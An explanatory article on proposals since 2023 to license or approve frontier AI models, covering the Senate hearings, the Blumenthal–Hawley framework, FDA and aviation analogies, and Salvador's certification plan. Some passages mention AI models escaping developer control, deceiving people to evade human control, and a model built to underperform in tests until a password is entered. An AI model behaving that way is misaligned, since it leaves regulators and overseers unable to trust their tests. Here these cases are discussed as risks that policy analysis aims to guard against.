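# Licensing and Government Approval of Frontier AI Models: The Proposals Since 2023

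## What it would mean for a government to approve an AI model

Under proposals to license frontier AI models, a developer would need a government's permission before releasing its most capable systems, much as a US drug maker needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new medicine. The idea was prominent in the US Senate in 2023, lost ground over the next two years and came back in 2026, first through executive action and then in bills. Democrats won both houses of Congress that November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) found support in both parties for binding rules on frontier models, but it called the scope and timing of any law uncertain with a Republican president in office.

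A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable yet built. The same model can write software, answer questions about biology and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Few companies can afford the computing power to train one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American developers, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek compete with them. "Release" means making a model available outside the company, whether to a few selected partners or to everyone.

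The proposals aim to prevent a short list of harms. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, by the law firm Baker Botts (2026), a draft bill that Anthropic sent to members of Congress in 2026 names three: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model escaping its developer's control. Biased hiring software and faked photographs are mostly outside this debate. The harms at issue have not happened yet. Baker Botts counted no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion in the incidents that the leading laboratories have disclosed.

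### Four degrees of power over a release

The mildest thing a government can do is require disclosure. The developer must publish something such as a safety plan or a report on each new model, but is then free to release the model. Advisory testing goes a little further. A tester examines the model and reports to the developer, the government or both, but cannot stop the release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. Under mandatory testing with a power to block, the developer must put its model through tests, and a public authority can stop or reverse the release if the results are bad enough. Under approval before release, the developer cannot release the model until the authority approves it.

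Bills often blur the lines between required approval, a power to block release, advisory testing, and disclosure. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the government does nothing, for example because the office is short of staff and the test results go unread. If the model needs approval, it stays unreleased. Under the other three, the developer can release it. The further question that separates a power to block from advisory testing and disclosure is what the government can do once it believes a model is dangerous.

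| Degree of power | If the government does nothing | If the government thinks the model dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The model goes out | It can warn the public |
| Advisory testing | The model goes out | It can pass on the findings and ask the developer to wait |
| Mandatory testing with a power to block | The model goes out once the developer has met the testing rules | It can order a halt, or ask a court for one |
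| Approval before release | The model stays unreleased | It can withhold approval |

Two bills from 2026 differ on whether a model needs government approval before release. Anthropic's draft would require developers to test their models and would bring in outside evaluators, who would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Only that department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. It would have to point to a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. If the department never went to court, the model would stay on sale. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would instead require a new federal department to approve each advanced model before deployment, according to Tom's Guide in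 *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a separate draft that would let the government block models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The default matters because it determines whether the developer or the government bears the burden of delay and doubt. When a developer needs approval before release, a slow agency costs the developer money, so the developer has a strong reason to hand over good evidence early. When a model can be released unless the government objects, doubt favours release, and officials must build a case in limited time. Neither default is safe in itself, because an overworked agency keeps useful models off the market under the first and lets dangerous ones through under the second.

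All this concerns the law as written. In practice, a developer may wait for government approval that no statute requires, perhaps because it fears losing contracts or provoking harsher government action. Critics call this de facto licensing.

### How approval works for drugs and aircraft

Until 1962, a drug maker's application in the United States took effect automatically unless the FDA ordered otherwise. Congress then required the agency's affirmative approval, as the Supreme Court (1973) recounted in a dispute over older medicines. The change followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of newborns abroad. *Part III* of the FDA's official history says the United States narrowly averted this disaster because the drug had not won approval there at the time. The FDA had therefore kept thalidomide off the market with only the power to object.

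Today a company can invent a compound and test it on animals without asking the FDA's permission. Before it tries the drug on people, it must file an Investigational New Drug application, which contains the animal data, manufacturing details, the study plan and information about the investigators. Under the U.S. Code's section on *New drugs*, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold", for instance because the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the participants. The newer law thus keeps the older default for trials, under which a company may proceed unless the agency objects. Holds are rare, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients.

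Trials on people usually run in three phases:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and refine the questions | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug benefits patients, and catch rarer side effects | About 25–30% |

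Multiply the FDA's percentages and only six or seven drugs in every hundred that enter Phase 1 get past Phase 3.

The company then files a New Drug Application, which must include everything it knows about the drug, from the animal studies to the proposed label. If the file is incomplete, the FDA can refuse to take it. Otherwise the review takes six to ten months, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. Specialists each examine their own part, inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or withheld data, and a senior official decides. The statute gives the agency 180 days, or longer if the applicant agrees, to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing. If the agency misses the deadline, the company still cannot sell the drug until an approval takes effect.

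The company has to show that the drug is safe and that it works. The legal standard for effectiveness is "substantial evidence", meaning adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. For decades this generally meant two large trials. In 1997 Congress changed the law to let the FDA accept one good trial with confirmatory evidence. In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy Vinay Prasad made a single pivotal trial the default, as BioPharma Dive reported. Former officials objected to how the agency developed and announced the change (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

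A company whose drug is refused approval can appeal to a federal court, which must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The FDA can also withdraw approval, after notice and a hearing, if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or casts doubt on whether it works. If the drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. Withdrawing approval takes a drug out of pharmacies, but it could not recall an AI model whose parameters are already on thousands of private computers.

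The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written at length on the FDA, calls this combination of required experiments and a veto "approval regulation" in the draft *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He leaves open whether approval regulation serves medicine well, which scholars still dispute.

Aircraft also need government approval, a process the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divides into seven phases in *How it Works* (2026). The agency and the manufacturer first settle the "certification basis", the set of rules that the particular design has to meet, and the agency can add special conditions if needed. The manufacturer then writes a plan for showing compliance with each rule by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. FAA staff inspect prototypes, check the engineering data and oversee flight tests. Finally, the agency issues a type certificate,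 which approves the design, and a production certificate, which allows the manufacturer to build copies of it. According to the FAA, a wholly new type takes between five and nine years. The agency delegates part of the work, under its oversight, to qualified outsiders and to units inside the manufacturers. The main difference from drug approval is that the FDA weighs benefit against harm for patients, while the FAA checks a design against standards it set before testing began.

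### What the permission attaches to

Aviation regulators certify an aircraft's design and its manufacturer separately. In the AI debate, people use the word "licence" for both approval of a model and permission for a company. To license a company, a government would judge its security, staff and testing procedures, and could revoke the licence if these deteriorated. The company might then release several models under one licence. To approve a model, the government would have to judge that system on its own test results.

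In 2023 Senate testimony excerpted in the AI Now Institute's history of the "FDA for AI" idea, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for both an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and specific tests that a model would have to pass before deployment. The Sanders–Casar bill also combines the two approaches, with authorisation for the company and approval for each model. Either approach has a drawback on its own. Developers revise their models often, so under model-by-model approval somebody has to decide which revisions make a new model. A company licence avoids that problem, but the regulator may then know a lot about the firm's procedures and rather little about what its latest model can do.

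A government can also require a licence at different stages. Markus Anderljung and his co-authors, in a 2023 paper that the AI Now Institute quotes, raised the possibility of requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, "and potentially to develop it as well". Testers can examine a finished model before it is released, but a licence to develop comes before training, when the regulator can only judge the company and its plans. However, a development licence also covers models that a developer uses internally and never releases. Drug law has no close equivalent to a development licence, since a chemist needs no FDA approval to make a new molecule.

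### Which models would count

No serious proposal would require approval for every piece of AI software, so each one needs a rule for picking out frontier models. The usual candidate is a compute threshold, which covers any model whose training used more than a set number of simple arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). California's frontier AI law of 2025, which requires disclosure but not approval, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,000 years to reach that number, while ten thousand such chips working together would need a little under four months.

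Counting operations is useful because a developer can estimate the total before training begins, from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. But the total measures the computation used to train a model and is only a rough guide to what the model can do. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it. Some drafters therefore add or substitute other tests. Anthropic's policy framework, the basis of its bill, would cover only companies that train very large models and also have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the head of the new department would set the criteria and keep updating them. The News International calls this a "rolling threshold" in *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. Such a threshold could keep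 pace with the technology, but a company planning a training run would be less certain whether the rules will apply to it.

### An older idea, and four positions on it

The comparison with the FDA predates the chatbots that made it well known. Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Justice Department, made it in a 2016 blog post and developed it in a 2017 law review article, both titled *An FDA for Algorithms*. He had in mind self-driving cars, stock-trading programs and software that screens job applicants. The agency he proposed could use increasingly strict powers. At the mildest level, it could set standards and sort algorithms by complexity, from fully predictable programs to systems that can improve themselves, while leaving the great majority alone. More strictly, it could require disclosure. At the "hard-edged" end, it could forbid the sale of certain algorithms until their makers had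 shown them to be safe and effective for their intended use, with satisfactory measures against misuse.

Tutt's examples show why the analogy was easier to draw then. He suggested that a self-driving system might have to show with 95% confidence that it would have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a benchmark taken from 2012 road statistics. The agency could also approve a cruise-control program for highways only and punish anyone who marketed it for other roads. Unlike a car, a frontier model has no single intended use, and there is no accident rate to use as a benchmark for an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes its developer's control.

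Today's debate has four main positions. Supporters of approval before release want a model to stay inside the company until a public authority judges it safe enough. Supporters of mandatory testing with a power to block want every frontier model tested, but would allow its release unless the authority finds a serious danger and intervenes. Others favour testing that informs developers and officials but leaves the release decision to the developer. Opponents of any control before release would rely on disclosure, existing law and liability after harm occurs. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson called licensing a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". The four sides disagree mainly about whether tests can show that a model is safe enough, whether release is the right moment to intervene, and whether an agency with this much power could stay competent and independent of the companies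 it oversees.

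## The 2023 proposals: the Senate hearings and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Licensing entered the Senate's debate on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A Judiciary subcommittee chaired by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, with the Republican Josh Hawley as ranking member, heard three witnesses: Altman, the IBM executive Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience known for his criticism of AI companies. Blumenthal began by playing remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken by a software clone of his voice. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he then said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now had to do better on AI. His opening list of remedies did not include licensing, but he wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known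 risks and let independent researchers examine them, and he wanted the most dangerous uses restricted or banned.

### What the witnesses proposed

A few minutes later, Altman suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above some level of capability. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English, Altman proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences. Its safety standards would be based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would check whether each model met the thresholds.

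Altman did not want these rules to apply to the models of the day. When Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she could not picture a licensing scheme for so vast a technology, he replied that he was thinking of models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how a statute might draw the line. Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest rule, though Congress would have to change it as training methods improved (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He preferred a list of capabilities, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. Specialists can try to measure how much a model helps with a pathogen, but a regulator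 would have to decide how much persuasion is too much, since almost any fluent chatbot can persuade somebody of something.

Marcus took the FDA as his model. Before a company introduces a product to 100 million people, he told Kennedy, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". The developer would have to make a safety case arguing that the product's benefits outweigh its harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge that case. Marcus also wanted an agency to monitor products after release, with the power to recall them, and public funding for research on more trustworthy kinds of AI.

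Marcus based his argument for recall on an episode from the previous winter, when Microsoft's chatbot Sydney advised a journalist to get a divorce. Microsoft left Sydney on the market, although Meta had earlier pulled a troubled model called Galactica. Marcus said that in Microsoft's place he would have withdrawn Sydney for a time. He would let research continue but treat release on a huge scale differently. He suggested that a company could first offer a product to one million or ten million people, much as drug trials start small, and find the problems before it reached a billion.

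Altman and Marcus agreed on the need for an agency, and Hirono and Graham treated them as allies on licensing, but the two men had different tests in mind. Altman's agency would compare a model with thresholds fixed in advance, roughly as the FAA does with aircraft. Marcus's reviewers would weigh a model's benefits against its harms, as the FDA does with drugs. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen and also speed up the search for vaccines would fail Altman's test, however much it helped with vaccines. It might pass Marcus's if the reviewers thought the benefit large enough and the safeguards good enough.

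Montgomery wanted neither. IBM favoured "precision regulation", which meant regulating particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, rather than the technology itself. A company using AI for a high-risk purpose would have to assess its impact and show how the system performed on tests for bias and other harms. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine. She opposed a new agency because she did not want to delay action on present harms and existing regulators had already claimed authority in their own fields. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, answered that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed, and she agreed.

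Hirono's objection was more basic. She did not see how a regulator could classify a model by its use when a person can ask the same model for a joke or for material to defraud voters. This is a difficulty for IBM's position. An official can write rules for a bank's credit-scoring program because it has one use, but a frontier model has many, and the harms that worried Altman might come from a single customer. Rules based on use would still cover banks, employers and hospitals, which matter more to most people's daily lives than pathogens do.

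Montgomery was also less firm than her opening statement suggested. Lindsey Graham, the South Carolina Republican, asked whether a company should need a licence to produce one of these tools, and she said it potentially should for some of them. She later told Cory Booker of New Jersey that she could imagine the need for a specialised agency.

### What the senators said for and against

Graham argued for a licence as a form of consumer protection. He said the ways to protect consumers from a product were statutes, lawsuits and agencies, but AI had no statute and nobody was sure about the lawsuits. He pointed out that companies need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a nuclear power plant, and that the commission governs how they build it. He wanted an agency for AI that "issues them a license and can take it away", and he expected the threat of going out of business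 to keep companies careful. Altman agreed. Graham also warned that the United States would never quite get this right without doing something about China.

The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham and three Democrats, Dick Durbin, Peter Welch and Booker, as supporters of a federal AI agency. Welch had concluded that Congress could not keep up with the technology by itself. He compared the moment to when Congress set up an independent commission to deal with the railroads.

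Kennedy was more doubtful. Before questioning the witnesses, he asked them to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it in a harmful way, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone. On Marcus's FDA-style review he said, "I'm not sure I agree with it, but that's a good one." When he asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the agency, Altman said he loved his current job.

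Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, and the witnesses raised many of the concerns that came up in later debate. Altman feared that heavy rules would slow American companies while China or somebody else moved ahead, and that small companies could not survive a burden that a company like his could bear. He therefore wanted the regulatory pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He had earlier asked senators to spare start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which the government might appear to act while the rules did little except keep small competitors out. Montgomery worried that companies would meanwhile escape responsibility for the harm they were already causing.

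Hawley said a hundred years of experience showed that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". Instead, he wanted a federal law letting anyone harmed by generative AI sue the developer, alone or in a class action, without waiting for an official to act. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he pointed out that litigation can last a decade. He also thought existing law had gaps, for instance when a foreign government spreads billions of false messages, none of which matters much alone. Hawley replied that the threat of a suit would be powerful in itself, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

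Both men had a point, since the prospect of damages can change a company's behaviour years before any verdict, and judges are harder for one industry to capture than a specialised agency is. But damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay, and a developer could not pay the claims from a pandemic.

Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years and a federal prosecutor before that, worried less about motives than about competence. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and above all scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around 'em". He could think of five failures for each success in government regulation, a judgement he applied to the FDA too, but he was still leaning towards an agency.

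### From the hearing to a blueprint

Hawley moved towards licensing within weeks. On 7 June Axios' *Scoop* (2023) published the five principles he was circulating to colleagues, one of which would require licences to create generative AI models. The others were a right to sue over harm from AI models, fines for collecting sensitive personal data without consent, limits on offering AI to children, and a ban on imports of AI technology from China. The list named no agency to issue the licences and set no threshold for needing one, so taken literally it would require a licence even for a student training a small image generator.

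In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out a general scheme for addressing the problem that Ossoff had put to Altman. Its 24 authors included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper gives three reasons why frontier models might need rules of their own. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and be hard to detect. Companies struggle to prevent misuse of a model after releasing it widely. Models can also spread quickly, and other people can then get around the original safeguards.

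The proposal starts with standards for what a careful developer does, which governments, companies and others would agree on and keep revising. Regulators would then need to see what developers are doing, through registration, reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Enforcement would come last. According to the proposal, voluntary certification would help but probably not be enough. A government could go further by empowering a supervisory authority to identify and punish violations, or by licensing the deployment of frontier models and potentially their development. Licensing is therefore one of several ways to make companies follow standards that already exist. The proposal warns against both over-regulating and moving too slowly.

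They also proposed a first set of standards. A developer would test each model for dangerous capabilities and for how well people can control it, and have outside experts examine the results. It would then follow a fixed procedure to decide whether to release the model without restrictions, release it with safeguards, or not release it. After release, it would repeat the assessment whenever someone learned something important about the model's capabilities. They also suggested stricter practices for future models, such as assessing risks before training and avoiding large jumps in capability between generations.

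The paper's definition covers models that *could* have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, because many precautions have to be taken before anyone knows whether a model has them. Its examples of such capabilities include enabling a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon and evading human control through deception. It excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones such as a program that designs toxic compounds, since lawmakers can target those directly. To find the models that might qualify, the paper suggests starting with those that took a very large amount of computation to train. But it acknowledges that its definition is not precise enough for a regulation. This is a problem for a licensing agency, because companies have to know whether they need a licence.

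The subcommittee met again on 25 July, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as witnesses. By then the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments, and Blumenthal praised the administration for recognising the need to act, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). He wanted to go further, and *US Senate pt. II*, a newsletter by Godsoe, quotes him as having "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency".

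### The framework of September 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their joint plan on 8 September. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), has five paragraphs. The first, on licensing, proposes an independent oversight body that would register companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition.

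The senators in effect combined Altman's and Montgomery's ways of choosing what to regulate. The rules would cover GPT-4 because of its general abilities, and facial recognition because of how people use it. This made the scheme much wider than anything in the frontier AI paper, which excluded narrow systems. Few companies could build a model like GPT-4 in 2023, but a modest-sized firm can build facial recognition software. To cover both, the oversight body would have needed expertise in policing and identity checks as well as in pathogens and computer security. The senators also went further than Altman on general-purpose models. He had told Hirono that current models did not need a licensing scheme, but they used GPT-4, his company's current model, as their example of one that did.

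To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain four programmes:

- **Risk management**, which the text does not describe further.
- **Testing before deployment**, with no particular tests or results required.
- **Data governance**, presumably covering how the company collects and handles the data it trains on.
- **Incident reporting**, so that the company reports when something goes wrong.

Under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, developers would register information about their models. The oversight body could audit companies that applied for licences and would work with other enforcers, perhaps including state attorneys general with their own enforcement powers. It would also report on technical progress and economic effects such as job losses.

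The framework reflected objections Hawley had raised in May. The oversight body's staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules, to limit regulatory capture and the movement of officials into industry jobs, and people harmed by AI would be able to sue. Congress would also make clear that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI. The rest of the framework called for export controls against China, Russia and other adversaries, disclosure about training data and model safety, and protections for consumers and children.

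### What the framework left undefined

The framework sets no threshold for which models need a licence. Whether a model is "sophisticated" is a matter of judgement, and GPT-4 is a single example from a time when models were improving quickly. A developer with a model slightly weaker than GPT-4, or equal to it in programming and worse at everything else, could not have told whether it needed a licence. The senators also did not adopt the exemption Altman had proposed for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects. If GPT-4 had remained the standard, the number of companies that needed a licence would have grown each year as cheaper models caught up.

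The framework also sets no standard of safety. All four conditions concern the company's conduct rather than the model's properties. A company could run a thorough testing programme, find that its new model gives real help to someone making a weapon, report this faithfully and still satisfy every condition as written. Perhaps the senators meant the oversight body to refuse or withdraw the licence at that point, but revocation, which both Graham and Altman had thought essential, does not appear in the text.

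It is also unclear how far the framework required approval before a model's release. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described it as restricting work on models like GPT-4 to companies with licences. On that reading, an unlicensed company could not begin such work. A licensed company, though, would only have to register information about its next model, and nothing in the text would stop it from releasing that model while officials studied it. The framework is therefore better understood as a plan to license companies than to approve models.

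Unlike drug law, the framework has no deadline for granting a licence, no route of appeal, and no transitional rule for companies, such as OpenAI, that were already selling the models it covers. Delays in the oversight body's first year could therefore have stopped these companies' work.

The framework was five paragraphs long, and Blumenthal did not present it as a finished statute. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that he called it a milestone and hoped to have a detailed proposal ready for Congress by the end of the year. Congress could have filled some of the gaps, such as the missing deadlines and appeals, by copying provisions from earlier licensing laws. The threshold and the standard of safety were harder to write because they required knowing which capabilities were dangerous enough to require a license and how to measure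 them. In 2023, the people who had thought most about this said their own definition was not ready for use in law.

The subcommittee held a hearing on the framework on 12 September, with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, among the witnesses. "Make no mistake, there will be regulation", Blumenthal said in his opening statement. "The only question is how soon and what?" (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). At a later hearing, he still listed licensing among the framework's principles (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). By 2025, however, Altman was arguing against government approval of releases, and the bill on advanced AI that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced that year centred on testing.

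## The case for approval before release

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework did not settle which models would need a licence or how safe they would have to be. Over the following year, researchers outside Congress worked on both questions. They also considered why a government should hold a model back when anyone it harmed could sue the developer afterwards, a point on which Hawley and Marcus had disagreed.

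### Why not punish the developer afterwards?

Suing a developer would not undo a pandemic, even if the developer could pay the damages. In *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, Cole Salvador identifies two more weaknesses in relying on lawsuits. Victims usually have to prove negligence, which is hard when even the developer cannot fully explain why its model did something. Courts are also unlikely to find a company negligent if it took its industry's usual precautions, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to develop better ones.

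A developer's interest can differ greatly from the public's. Suppose a new model has one chance in 1,000 of causing a $10 trillion disaster, an expected public loss of $10 billion. A developer worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $100 million. Suppose also that a careful review would cost $1 billion in delay and catch half of the dangerous models. The review would save the public an expected $5 billion, but the developer's owners would rather skip it. If the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the review would save only an expected $500 million, and the public should want to skip it too. Salvador accepts that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of most of these harms, so supporters and opponents of approval can both choose numbers that suit them.

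Officials who act only after harm also depend on others to find it. According to the AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?*, their cases often begin with bad press, a whistleblower, consumer reports or an outside researcher's audit, which leaves the hardest part of the work to the people with the fewest resources.

A developer knows far more about its model than any official does, and it profits from releasing the model. Salvador compares AI today with American medicine in 1937, when the S.E. Massengill company began selling a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, an antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A toxicity test would have caught the poison, but the law did not require one. The next year Congress required companies to submit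 evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Officials today would find it harder to say which test a frontier model needs.

Supporters expect approval before release to produce knowledge about AI models as well as keep dangerous ones off the market. In AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak cite the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a motive to find out. Myers West and Kak think the same could happen with AI systems, which are just as opaque to outsiders. They add that a rich technology company can treat a fine as an annual budget item. By contrast, a drug company cannot sell a drug without satisfying the FDA.

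Requiring approval before release could also ease the race between developers. Salvador cites a 2024 report that OpenAI pressed its safety staff to hurry their tests to meet a launch date. If every developer has to pass the same review, a cautious company loses less by testing thoroughly. Salvador also borrows Carpenter's argument that drug makers have good reason to be honest about one product because they will need approval for the next. The argument is weaker for aircraft makers, which bring out new designs less often. Salvador suggests this may explain why Boeing was willing to mislead the FAA about the 737 MAX.

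### Salvador's plan, step by step

Salvador bases his plan on the way the FAA certifies aircraft. He proposes a new agency, the Federal AI Administration, inside the Department of Energy, though he thinks the Commerce Department could also do the job. The agency would oversee any model whose planned training would use more than 10^26 operations. The developer would need the agency to approve training, then accept its testing plans, and finally approve the model's release.

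Suppose a company is considering a model that will take 3 × 10^26 operations to train. While its engineers are still collecting ideas, the company talks informally with the agency about which features it could later show to be safe. It then reports how much computation it expects to use, and because the figure is above the threshold, the project enters the certification process. The agency could also include a project slightly below the threshold, or one with an unusual design.

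Before training, the agency sets up a board of its own officials and independent machine-learning experts, and the company applies for permission to train. The application describes the model's architecture, its training data and how the company plans to release it. It also covers the training timetable, the safety measures and the security of the data centres, since anyone who stole the finished model would not need to train one.

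The most unusual part of the application is the company's forecast of how well the model will perform on standard tests at several checkpoints during training, with a margin of error and supporting evidence. If the company overestimates the model's ability, it pays for precautions it does not need, and if it underestimates, the agency may pause the run. The agency authorises training once the board has checked the forecasts and the precautions.

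A training run takes months, and Salvador wants to use that time to reduce the delay from paperwork at the end. During the run, inspectors check that the promised precautions are in place. The company tests the model at each checkpoint and revises its forecasts if the results fall outside the margin. The board could stop a run if, for example, the model already matched the best models in the world a third of the way through and was likely to improve a lot more.

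Meanwhile the agency and the company write the two documents that Salvador borrows from aviation. The agency does most of the work on the certification basis, and the company does most of the work on a plan for meeting each requirement by experiment. Aviation's requirements are very exact. An airliner's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and the Airbus A380 had 32 special conditions. An AI agency might likewise set a maximum rate of harmful answers on a test for bias. If the model turned out to be able to use the internet by itself, the agency might add a rule that it must respect websites' instructions to automated visitors.

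Salvador's plan sets out a procedure for agreeing on a safety standard but leaves most of the standard's content to be written later. He does not list the requirements, and says an adequate list would probably be longer than his report.

The company tests the finished model itself and must try to draw out the worst behaviour the model is capable of. The agency watches some of the tests and repeats a sample of them without telling the company which ones. With full access to the model, it can also run its own private tests. Some requirements are too abstract for a single experiment to test, so the company has to combine several results into a written argument that the model meets them.

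If the board is not convinced, it can ask for more evidence. The company can also change the model, but must then repeat a large sample of the tests, or it can ask to release the model in a more limited setting where the requirement in question does not apply. Once the model meets every requirement, the agency issues a deployment card that states where and how the company may use it. Any other use is illegal, including use inside the company.

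Certification does not expire, but the company and the agency keep testing the model after release as people find new ways to get more out of it. The company reports harms and near misses to a central database. It also tells the agency when it plans to retrain the model to fix a problem, and can usually keep the model on the market while the agency checks the change. Inspectors visit the company, and the agency can fine it or suspend or revoke the certificate.

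### How much of it looks feasible

Salvador lists thirteen objections to his own plan. He calls three shallow, four blurry and five deep. He does not grade the remaining one, the general question of whether some other kind of regulation would work better.

Salvador is least worried about secret training, because few data centres can handle a frontier training run, the money is hard to hide, and cloud companies could check their customers' identities as banks do. He thinks secret use is a much harder problem. A company could get one model approved and then deploy a different one, or copy a new model and use it internally before the agency has finished its review. Researchers have also shown that a developer can build a model that performs poorly in tests until somebody enters a password. Salvador compares this with Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million diesel cars with devices that cut emissions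 only during laboratory tests. An employee eventually told regulators what the devices did, so Salvador wants strong protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

His threshold would go out of date sooner than the rest of his plan. In 2024 nobody was known to have trained a model above 10^26 operations, and reaching the abilities he associated with that threshold would have cost over $150 million. He cites a projection that the same abilities will cost about $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. The agency would want to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable, but also to lower it to keep catching dangerous models. He considers the number of firms a minor problem because so few can afford frontier training. But the number of firms under review would stay small only if the agency kept raising the threshold, and each increase would exempt models of a kind it once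 thought worth reviewing.

Salvador also sees delay as a serious problem, because no developer's lead in AI lasts long. He hopes reviews would speed up with practice, as they did at the FDA, where the median review of a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. That would still be a long wait for a frontier model. He also assumes that developers release a new generation every one or two years. A company that released several models a year would have to put several through review at once, and the agency would need more of the experts he already expects it to struggle to recruit; about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government.

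He also rates two other tasks as deep problems: writing a complete list of requirements and designing tests that prove a model meets them. His most urgent recommendations are therefore preparatory: better tests, early work on the requirements, and better tracking of large computing projects. He also suggests that a government could start with approval before release and add approval before training later. The agency could then be smaller at first, but the theft of newly trained models would be left to other laws.

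### What two institutes take from the FDA

The AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and others to compare AI regulation with drug regulation. One lesson in the group's first memo, *FDA for AI* (2024), is that requiring companies to keep records makes their staff think harder about what they are doing and gives enforcers evidence to use against the companies later.

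The institute's researchers also think AI policy has focused on risk and neglected whether the products work. Their chapter *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that regulators should judge safety and effectiveness together. Emilia Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* begins with an example from the early drug trade that shows why effectiveness matters. Clark Stanley, a cowboy, sold snake oil as medicine and became a byword for remedies that do nothing. Effectiveness is harder to judge for a frontier model, which has no single intended use, but an agency could still ask a developer to prove particular claims, such as that a model gives accurate medical advice.

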